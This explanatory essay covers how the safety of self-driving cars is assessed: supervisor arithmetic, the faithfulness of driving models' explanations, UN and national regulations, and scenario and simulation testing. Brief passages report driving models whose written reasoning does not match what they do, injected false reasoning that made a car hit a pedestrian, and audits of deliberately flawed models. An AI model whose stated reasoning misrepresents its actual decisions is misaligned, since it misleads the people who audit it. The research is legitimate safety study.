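A system that fails in this way once every 10,000 miles fails 100 times per million miles. If the human supervisor misses 10% of those failures, the car crashes 10 times per million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated a rate of roughly 4 police-reported crashes per million miles for ordinary human drivers, so the owner would be safer driving without the system. If developers make the system ten times as reliable and the human still misses 10% of failures, the rate falls to 1 crash per million miles, about a quarter of the rate for ordinary drivers.

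But a driver who sees a failure once every 100,000 miles may go years without one and stop expecting them. The next table compares a driver who always misses the same share of failures with one who misses a larger share as failures become rarer. The figures are invented, but controlled experiments have found that people do miss a larger share of failures when they are rare.

| Miles between failures | Crashes per million miles if the human always misses 10% | Miss rate if attention fades | Crashes per million miles if attention fades |
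|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 40% | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.8 |

If the supervisor's attention fades, a system that is ten times as reliable makes the car and supervisor together only two and a half times as safe, and no safer than an ordinary driver. A smaller improvement can even increase crashes, from 10 to 15 per million miles if the developers halve the failures from 100 to 50 and the miss rate triples to 30%. Once failures fall below 10 per million miles, crashes stay below the original 10 even if the supervisor misses every failure. In this example, a car that fails once per million miles is fairly safe, but the supervisor contributes little, reducing crashes from 1 to 0.8 per million miles.

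The simple calculation also assumes that the driver's misses are independent of the machine's failures, which can make its prediction too low or too high. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera and a driver at the same time. Suppose a driver would miss 5% of failures in good light and 50% in glare, and that glare affects a tenth of all miles but accounts for half of the machine's failures. The driver's miss rate is then 9.5% averaged over all miles but 27.5% averaged over the failures, so the car crashes almost three times as often as the calculation predicts. If the machine instead fails mostly at things people find easy, such as following a police officer's signals, the car crashes less often than predicted. The calculation also leaves out crashes that the driver causes by taking over when the car was right.

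The same arithmetic makes it hard to learn from a supervised fleet how the car would do alone. A fleet with one crash per million miles might have a system that fails 10 times over that distance and drivers who miss 10% of the failures, or a system that fails twice and drivers who miss half. Without a human, the first system would crash five times as often as the second. To tell the two systems apart, the developer has to work out which takeovers prevented a crash and which happened because the driver was nervous or in a hurry. This usually involves rerunning each scene in simulation.

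## The view that the system must be understood first

Driving records, tests and supervised miles all show how a car behaved in situations it has already met. People who want the system understood first point out that a car on public roads will keep meeting new ones. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To show that a car will be safe in a situation it has never met, somebody needs a reason to expect it to behave well there.
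2. A record or a test gives such a reason only for situations like those in the sample.
3. For any other situation, the reason must come from some knowledge of how the system decides.

The second premise is harder to meet than it looks, because the situations have to be alike for the network. Whether the network responds to a pedestrian in a wheelchair as it does to one on foot depends on which image features it has learned to use.

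Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found that driving models can score well without using camera images. They trained vision-language models to plan a car's path from camera images and a text giving the car's speed, recent motion and route. A version that also wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100 in simulated driving. A version with no reasoning and no images scored 92.5. A version with images and reasoning but no text about motion and route scored only 79.2. The models had mostly learned to continue whatever the car was already doing, which works until something unexpected is in the road. The test made it easier to score well without images, since it looked only three seconds ahead and the other vehicles did not react to the car. But a developer who saw only the first score would not have known that the cameras contributed almost nothing.

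Song and colleagues conclude that even if such a model's plan appears safe, "its underlying safety-relevant logic cannot be reliably verified". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Fazl Barez and colleagues, similarly calls for audits "not just of model outputs, but also of the reasoning" behind them when language models are put to sensitive uses.

Another reason crash investigators want an explanation is that knowing why a car failed lets them work out where else it would fail in the same way. Cruise did not tell NHTSA what caused the defect behind its June 2022 crash.

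Explanations also matter for legal responsibility. A negligence case usually depends on whether a company took reasonable care against a danger it could have foreseen. If nobody can predict what a network will do, the company can argue that it could not have foreseen the crash, and the injured person will struggle to rebut this. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by making the company pay for any crash its car causes, even if it took reasonable care. Victims would then receive compensation without an explanation of the network, although investigators would still need one to prevent similar crashes.

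### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation serves these purposes only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate. An explanation that merely sounds plausible may reassure passengers even if it is false. Researchers can often test whether an explanation is faithful by changing only the supposed cause and seeing whether the car's action changes.

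Engineers have several ways to look for explanations. The oldest is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a camera image that most affected the output. Software can make one by calculating how much the driving command would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If the highlighted patch covers a cyclist, an engineer may conclude that the car slowed for the cyclist.

One test of this method is to apply it to a network whose weights are random numbers. Such a network has learned nothing, so there should be no sensible reasons to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that saliency methods and several others can still produce plausible explanations for random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis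 found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the thousands of comparisons involved. These results concern neural networks in general, but they mean that an engineer should trust a saliency map that highlights a cyclist only if the map looks clearly different once the driving network's weights are random.

Readable intermediate outputs, such as the object lists and predicted paths of a modular end-to-end system, are easier to test because an engineer can overwrite them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a strict standard. If someone changes the intermediate decision from keeping the lane to turning right, the car's path must turn right, and the original image must not be able to restore the old path by bypassing the changed decision.

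ORION, a research model, falls well short of this. It describes the scene, lists the important objects, and then recommends an action. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, took outputs that had made the simulated car slow down and replaced one part at a time. At many moments, changing the objects or the recommended action made no difference, but changing the general description, which included phrases such as "clear weather", did. Shuffling all the words into nonsense left the slowing effect intact, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it. An engineer who took ORION's object list as its reason for braking would have been wrong. The result may not carry over to systems like UniAD, whose intermediate outputs are not written in words.

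Other researchers look for meaning in the network's internal numbers. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate internal activity into text. One model writes a description of the activity and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, so the description has to carry real information. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team also checked them by other methods. In one test, automated investigators examined a model that researchers had deliberately given bad behavior, and those with the translations did better than those without. The published work is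 on language models, but developers could test a driving network in the same way, for example by training it to brake for blue cars and checking whether the tool reveals the flaw.

By December 2026, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Its tools for translating internal activity into text now help to monitor models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

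### Driving models that give reasons in words

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models output a one-sentence reason before each path, for example that the car should move left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the developers built training data to avoid flaws in earlier datasets, where some explanations were vague about what the car did or described the scene without identifying what mattered, and others cited events that had not happened yet. Each explanation in the new data is tied to a specific driving decision and includes only the factors behind it. According to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026), NVIDIA opened a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use in August 2026.

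Wayve also has a language benchmark, LingoQA, which grades a model's answers to questions about driving scenes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the benchmark treats language as a separate task, so a model could answer every question well and still drive for reasons unrelated to its answers.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasoning a model writes affects how it drives. They let four models write their reasoning, edited the text and had each model plan a path from the edited version. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They compared the remaining shift with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They also checked whether the path each model planned from its unedited text ended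 on the side the text had named.

| Model | Path change if the reasoning is deleted (cameras blanked = 100%) | Path change if the stated decision is altered | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | None | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's path usually matches the decision in its text, but the text is not the main cause, since deleting it changes the path much more than altering the decision does. The text and the path probably both follow from the same scene and driving instruction. The Alpamayo models respond more to what the words mean, yet the direction given in their text predicts their path no better than chance. This part of the test is crude, because many of the maneuvers are small and a car that moves left around a truck on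 a road bending right may still end up to the right of where it was pointing.

The 19% is also less damning than it may seem, because a car ought to depend mostly on its cameras, and the reasoning itself comes from what the cameras show. Encouragingly, when Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, the new reasoning no longer mentioned it. However, the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

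Nguyen and colleagues, who work at Uber, found a stronger link. They had Alpamayo-1.5 drive on an empty simulated street and replaced its reasoning with text about a car ahead. After six seconds, the vehicle had travelled 20 m less than it otherwise would have, about a third of the route. These effects would probably be smaller on real roads, because the simulator's images differ from the model's training images and may have weakened its vision. Both studies support the conclusion that the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's words influences its driving, and that ORION's words do not explain what it does, even though Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's stated intentions matched its actions more often than Alpamayo's did.

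When a car's written reasoning controls its driving, a mistake in that reasoning can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the curb in a simulation and fed Alpamayo-1.5 text stating that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it always stopped when it used its own reasoning. It also hit a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four trials, but the false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the way. If the written reasoning did not control the car, mistakes in it could not cause a crash, but it also would not explain the driving.

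Even an incomplete explanation may be useful as an alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that its path deviated 5.3 times as much when its stated reasons also changed as when they stayed the same. A runtime monitor could treat a sudden change in the stated reasons as a warning, whether or not those reasons are true.

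### Human drivers and medicines

Opponents reply that the argument would also rule out human drivers, whose thinking is just as opaque. People often make up reasons for what they did. A network is in some ways easier to investigate than a person, because engineers can rerun the same scene many times and change one detail each time.

The best answer is that people can anticipate how other people fail. A driver who sees the car ahead drifting over the line suspects that its driver is distracted or drunk, and keeps back. Parents expect a teenager to drive too fast with friends in the car. Nobody would have guessed that the word "depicts" could make ORION slow down. This difference is real, but it supports requiring a system to be predictable, and people can learn to predict a system without studying its inner workings. An attendant who has ridden the same shuttle for months can predict its stops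 from experience alone.

Opponents also point to medicine. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilize mood without knowing for certain why it works, as they once did with aspirin. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Opponents conclude that good evidence that something works is worth more than an explanation of why, and that rejecting the more accurate of two systems because it is harder to explain leads to avoidable deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the preference for interpretable systems against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice".

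The comparison supports the opponents only up to a point. A drug stays the same after its trial, while driving software changes every few weeks. There is also usually a doctor between the treatment and the patient, whereas a robotaxi acts on its own. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. Driving may also not require a choice between accuracy and explanation, since Waymo's cars have a strong safety record and produce intermediate outputs that engineers can read.

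### How much understanding is enough

The argument's conclusion is too strong, because knowing how the network decides is not the only possible reason to expect good behavior in a new situation. A runtime monitor can keep the car from hitting a kind of obstacle the network has never encountered, provided the sensors detect it and a rule covers it. A long driving record also puts an upper limit on the total risk from rare situations, but only while the software and the mix of situations stay the same.

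The argument is strongest when either of them changes, and even then it doesn't require anyone to understand everything. For the claim that a car yields to pedestrians at unmarked crossings at night, it helps to know whether the network responds to the person or to something that usually appears with a person, such as a streetlight or a curb ramp. Engineers can test this by removing the person from a scene, then the light, then the ramp. If only the person matters, and a seated person matters as much as a standing one, an assessor has some reason to expect the car to yield to a wheelchair user on a street unlike any in the tests. A company could put that result in its safety case next to the 3,000 successful encounters. It would have to repeat the experiment after each retraining and on any smaller version of the model that it builds to run in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models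 Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) notes that computing power and response time are limited there.

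## What regulators require

Regulators have mostly taken the view that manufacturers must make the case for their cars' safety and be audited. On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They are the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems at Level 3 and above, and both center on the safety case. Neither has requirements specific to end-to-end networks; governments have left those to a second phase of work.

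The two texts set the same technical requirements but differ in legal effect. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, mostly use type approval. Under that system, a government authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it, and the other members recognize the approval. GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTR No. 26 as a non-binding template, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

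Twelve members voted for the GTR, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, and three abstained, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notice on July 30, and governments have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month for it to take effect.

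### What a manufacturer must show

Japan's delegate told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes most of the steps in the process:

1. The manufacturer runs a safety management system that covers development, production and the years on the road. Internal and outside auditors check it periodically.
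2. The manufacturer tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It must show that its simulations are credible and explain their limitations.
3. It writes a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk within a stated operational design domain.
4. An authority reviews the case. It can run confirmatory tests of its own, or demand demonstrations and more evidence.
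5. The car carries a recorder for safety-related data. An amendment of May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.
6. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer monitors them, investigates safety-relevant incidents and reports them to the authority.

The requirements for driving are general. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and another requires a car that can't avoid a collision to try to make it less severe. Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements and prescribed no technology. A manufacturer can therefore use a runtime monitor to support its argument but doesn't have to install one.

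Confirmatory tests can refute a manufacturer's claim much more easily than they can support it. Suppose a company claims that its car fails to yield in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the authority stages 100 encounters. If the car passes them all, the authority can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. But two failures would be a strong reason to refuse approval, because the chance of two or more is less than 1% if the claim is true. The tests are therefore most useful as a check on the manufacturer's evidence, especially if the authority chooses situations that the company did not expect.

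Other requirements may be hard to check. In a September 2026 paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements, and that some of its assessments don't correspond to any requirement.

The driving record matters mainly after approval, when the cars are monitored. The European Commission has presented research on indicators that count near misses and risky behavior as well as crashes. In a dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. However, a self-driving car whose network misreads the scene may crash without first following another vehicle too closely.

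The rules also rely partly on people, because a Level 3 car has a fallback user. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety group ETSC asked for stricter wording. They want the system to hand over control only to someone who is in a position to use the controls and has responded appropriately. If the person isn't ready in time, the car would have to stop safely by itself.

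### The competent and careful driver

Both UN texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That standard is higher than matching the average driver, and it is harder to measure because there are no mileage figures for careful drivers alone.

A proposed passage of draft guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the standard as a general concept. Manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One company might compare its car with a model of a careful driver, as Waymo does in conflict scenarios. Another might list what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside a parked bus, and check that its car does the same. A third might use crash data from a carefully chosen group of drivers.

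This freedom suits a technology that is still changing, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. Since members of the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals, the most lenient authority could in effect set the standard for all of them. The World Forum has tried to prevent this by setting up a workshop where authorities compare how they apply the rules. The workshop first met in October 2026, and the Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

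A self-driving car could make the roads safer and still fail the UN standard, which requires it to match a careful driver. Suppose that human drivers in a city crash 4 times per million miles, and that people who are drunk, speeding or distracted do a tenth of the driving but have half the crashes. (These shares are invented.) The remaining, careful drivers then crash about 2.2 times per million miles. A self-driving car that crashes 3 times per million miles would make the roads safer if it replaced typical drivers, but it would fail the standard because it would crash about a third more often than careful drivers.

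But a car that crashed exactly as often per mile as the careful drivers, and drove half its miles empty, would crash 4.4 times for every million miles with a passenger, slightly more often than the drivers it replaced.

Manufacturers could apply the UN standard to each situation separately or only to the total crash rate. The second approach would let a manufacturer excuse failures like those of Waymo's cars around stopped school buses, while the first would not.

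The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets both aims. It requires the government to write safety principles intended to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act was not yet fully working when the World Forum voted. Putting it into practice still required secondary legislation, guidance and approval procedures, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*.

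### Auditing AI without a frame of reference

Before they finished the rules, governments knew that their inspectors were poorly equipped to audit learned systems. In early 2025, the UK and Germany proposed a UN group on AI in vehicles. Their proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), says that approval authorities and the technical services that test for them "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The World Forum agreed to create the group that March. A year later, Sweden's delegate said the way authorities should assess AI still needed clarifying.

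The group has so far drafted reference documents, not requirements. Its catalogue of April 2026, indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers 23 risks that arise at stages from the first specification to use on the road. They include black-box behavior, tampering with training data, and road conditions that differ from those in the training data. For each risk, the catalogue lists standards for managing it, such as ISO/PAS 8800. An inspector can use the catalogue to decide what to ask a manufacturer, but not to judge whether the answers are good enough.

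Software updates are harder to regulate. According to a later text from the UN work, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not keep learning in customers' cars. When a company retrains a network, it creates a new version that must be validated and assessed again. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different emphasis, with authorities auditing a manufacturer's "AI management system", meaning its processes for handling data, training models and controlling changes. According to the proposal, this would avoid the need for separate test procedures for each AI product and for new approvals when models are updated.

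That would be practical for a company that updates its cars every few weeks. But the authority would be approving how the company retrains its network, and might never examine the resulting network. Haddon-Cave criticized audits of military safety cases for the same weakness.

Japan addressed end-to-end systems directly in a paper in October 2026. It recognizes their benefits, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It is also concerned that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, reproduce their behavior, or find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes that governments first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need requirements of their own, and only then amend the rules.

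The subject is on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafting group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Under its mandate, the proposals must be based on performance and neutral between technologies, which could make it hard to write a rule for end-to-end networks alone.

Japan's concern about root causes also affects approval. In May 2026, SAE International proposed that a manufacturer whose system is involved in a collision during approval testing should have to analyze and explain the root cause, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show, before approval, that it had dealt with the cause. The explanation might be a faulty line of code in ordinary software, but a manufacturer using an end-to-end network may be able to show only that the retrained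 version no longer makes the mistake in that scene.

The UK and its vehicle approval agency have suggested that when a carmaker buys its driving system from a supplier such as Wayve, authorities could approve the system separately from the car. The supplier would then face an independent audit but would not have to repeat it for every model. The disadvantages, according to the UK's paper, are that the parties might withhold information and that it might be unclear who is legally responsible.

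### Before or after the cars are on the road

Jurisdictions differ most in whether a company must convince an authority before its cars drive themselves in public.

| Jurisdiction | What the company must show | To whom | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Test results, an audited safety management system and documents showing no unreasonable risk | A national approval authority | Before sale, with reporting afterwards | In force, with a limit on numbers for most uses |
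| UK | That the car can drive itself safely and legally, judged against the safety principles | The government | Before use as a self-driving vehicle, with monitoring afterwards | Act passed in 2024, detailed rules still to be completed |
| China | That Level 3 and 4 cars meet a mandatory national standard | National vehicle authorities | Before sale | Published, applies to new types from July 2027 |
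| California | Test miles and a description of the safety case | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Before each stage, with regular reports afterwards | Adopted in April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later |
| US federal government | Compliance with general vehicle standards, none of which covers how an automated system drives | Nobody in advance, since companies certify their own vehicles | NHTSA investigates afterwards | Performance standard in preparation |

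In the preamble to the EU's 2022 rules, the European Commission says it requires documents from the manufacturer as well as tests because these systems are complex. The European Transport Safety Council objected to a draft that let authorities check by audit alone whether a car complies with other countries' traffic rules. It wanted them to test the car on those countries' roads too.

The EU has also limited the risk by capping the number of cars. Under its scheme for fully automated vehicles, a company may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting that cap in March 2026, starting with valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

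Valet parking also gets stricter tests. The car may not exceed 30 km/h (19 mph) and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. Testers place an object behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and the authority decides what counts as a pass. From 30 km/h, a car braking at half the acceleration of gravity stops in about 7 m, so a rule against all collisions is reasonable here, though it wouldn't be on a motorway. The manufacturer specifies the smallest road user its system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. The result therefore depends partly on whether the authority accepts the manufacturer's choice.

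China's standard, GB 44721:2026, describes some of the required behavior in detail. At the UN, China's delegate said the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An inspector can watch a car do this without understanding its network. But these provisions apply only once the system has started an emergency maneuver, so they do not help with a silent failure. The provisions will apply to all vehicle types from July 2028.

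### California's staged permits

California requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. At each stage, testing must cover 50,000 miles for cars and other light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These distances are too short to measure the rate of deaths reliably, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

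California's DMV requires companies to describe how that evidence supports the safety case, but does not ask to see all of it because the material can be highly technical and very long, as the department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department also recognizes that there is no single overarching safety standard and lets companies say which methods they used. Companies must address AI safety, which the department treats as a separate subject because machine learning brings its own risks. The department can request more information about an incident, but its first decision depends heavily on the company's own summary.

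California has also abandoned disengagement reports, which counted every time a test car left automated mode. The department concluded that they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover if it follows a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The new reports should be more useful, but they could omit a typical failure of learned systems if a network that misjudges another driver doesn't count as malfunctioning. Companies must also report hard braking and collisions, which may reveal some of these failures.

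Other new powers let the state act quickly once something goes wrong. Police can send a company a notice when its car commits a moving violation, and the department can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather without withdrawing the permit. The state also collects data on the number of miles driven.

### Federal self-certification

The US federal government does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. A company whose robotaxi has an ordinary steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal permission to run it without a driver. If a car lacks equipment that the standards require, the company can apply for an exemption, for example by showing that the car is at least as safe overall as cars that comply. NHTSA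 now grants these exemptions with conditions that it can change as the driving system develops. It has also proposed changing several standards that assume a human driver, including those on windshield wipers and brakes.

Federal oversight of the driving itself depends largely on crash reports. Until 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, it had no systematic way of learning about them and relied on sources such as the news. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) gives figures for the period since the agency narrowed the order in June 2025. Companies had reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance by the end of that year, and the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July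 2026.

NHTSA's order gives the agency a practical way to find problems without first understanding the network. But it does not require companies to report mileage, so the agency cannot use it to compare their crash rates. It also reveals most problems only after a crash.

NHTSA announced on March 10, 2026 that it had started work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. Although the United States voted for the GTR, US law makes it difficult to copy. A federal standard must be practicable, and its requirements and test procedures must be objective. A rule requiring a car to stop for a dummy that crosses at a set speed would qualify, but one requiring a convincing safety case probably would not, because two assessors could read the same case and disagree. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations.

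An objective test would give companies a clear target and make it harder for a regulator to favor one of them. But a developer could train a network to pass the published test without making it much safer in other situations.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace the various state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. It is taking comments on the topics until July 31, 2027. Federal policy could therefore require companies to pass objective tests while leaving safety cases voluntary.

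## Whether tests and simulation find rare failures

Everyone in this debate accepts that tests find faults, but they disagree about whether tests can find enough of them before a driving system that no one fully understands is used on public roads. A safety case for such a system rests largely on tests. People who want the system understood first object that a test covers only a situation that somebody thought of or a simulator happened to produce.

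### Where test scenarios come from

A scenario is a short traffic situation, such as a car cutting in, with details that testers can vary. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), Waymo draws its scenarios from human drivers' crashes and near-crashes, its own test driving, and experts' knowledge of the car and the places where it will drive. Waymo stages many scenarios on a test track, records what the sensors detect and uses the recordings to simulate the same scenarios with each new version of the software.

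In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how testers can turn one situation, another vehicle cutting in ahead, into a set of tests. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to learn which gaps and relative speeds occur. For each combination of gap and speed, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They left out the trivial and impossible combinations and chose 36 of the rest, including more of the hardest ones. They ran each case three times because the same software may behave differently between runs.

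The team tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 driving skills, and a single collision meant failing that skill. Autoware passed 6. It hit no pedestrians in the 50 cases at a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases without one. Good results in one situation can therefore be a poor guide to results in another that looks much the same to a person.

Tests need to cover ordinary situations as well as strange ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

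### What coverage can mean

A cut-in with two variables is easy to test thoroughly, but a junction with ten variables, each with ten possible values, has 10 billion combinations. Simulating one per second would take more than 300 years. This "parameter explosion" is one reason Waymo sets its pass marks for groups of scenarios.

*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the conditions, behaviors and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody has a complete list of these, so in practice engineers measure how well their scenarios cover their data. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 200,000 scenarios from recordings of highway traffic, in which 100% coverage was possible under certain conditions. That figure means the scenarios represent everything relevant in the recordings, but the paper does not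 establish how much the recordings missed.

Engineers can estimate how often cars will have a new kind of encounter by using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out in the 1940s. The probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If a company has classified a million encounters, and 200 kinds appear only once, about one new encounter in 5,000 will be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into kinds, and it fails if the cars move to a different city. It also doesn't predict what the new kinds of encounter will be or whether the car will handle them.

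### Why random simulation is slow

Waymo doesn't weight its collision-avoidance scenarios by how often they occur, so they can't provide a crash rate. To estimate one, testers can simulate ordinary traffic at random and count the crashes. If the car crashes with probability p in each run, it will crash about np times in n runs. Chance typically moves that count up or down by its square root, so the typical relative error, e, is 1/√(np). Solving for n gives:

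n ≈ 1 / (p e²)

If the probability p of a crash in one run is one in a million, 100 million runs will produce about 100 crashes, and the resulting estimate of p will be within 10% of the true value about two-thirds of the time. Getting within 10% about 95% of the time takes almost four times as many runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for this. Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply in 1 run out of 10,000, and that the car crashes in 1 of every 100 such cut-ins, so its crash probability is one in a million. The testers change the simulation so that the cut-in happens in half of all runs, 5,000 times as often as in real traffic. In 20,000 runs they see about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. They count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash, which gives 0.02 crashes in 20,000 runs, or one in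 a million. This estimate is as precise as one from 5,000 times as many ordinary runs.

The method works only if every situation that could cause a crash still has some chance of occurring in the simulation. Even then, it can mislead. Suppose the car also has a second flaw, unrelated to cut-ins, that causes a crash once in a million runs. The 10,000 runs without a cut-in have only a 1% chance of revealing it. So 99 times out of 100, the testers will report half the true crash rate, and the other time they will report about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but a developer normally does the test once.

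### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure, but doesn't estimate how often failures occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) demonstrated it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a crosswalk. A learning program controls what the car cannot, such as sensor errors and the pedestrian's movements. Its training rewards collisions and penalizes improbable events.

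Suppose the car hits a pedestrian if its sensors miss them three times in a row, and each miss has a probability of 1 in 10. This sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The car also hits the pedestrian if they suddenly start to run (1 in 50) and the sensors miss them once (1 in 10), which has a probability of 1 in 500. A successful search finds the second sequence because it is more likely, so the engineers know which problem to fix first.

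Adaptive stress testing needs no knowledge of how the network works. One version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, so a developer could use it to compare a retrained network with its predecessor. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find crashes no driver could have avoided and to keep finding the same type.

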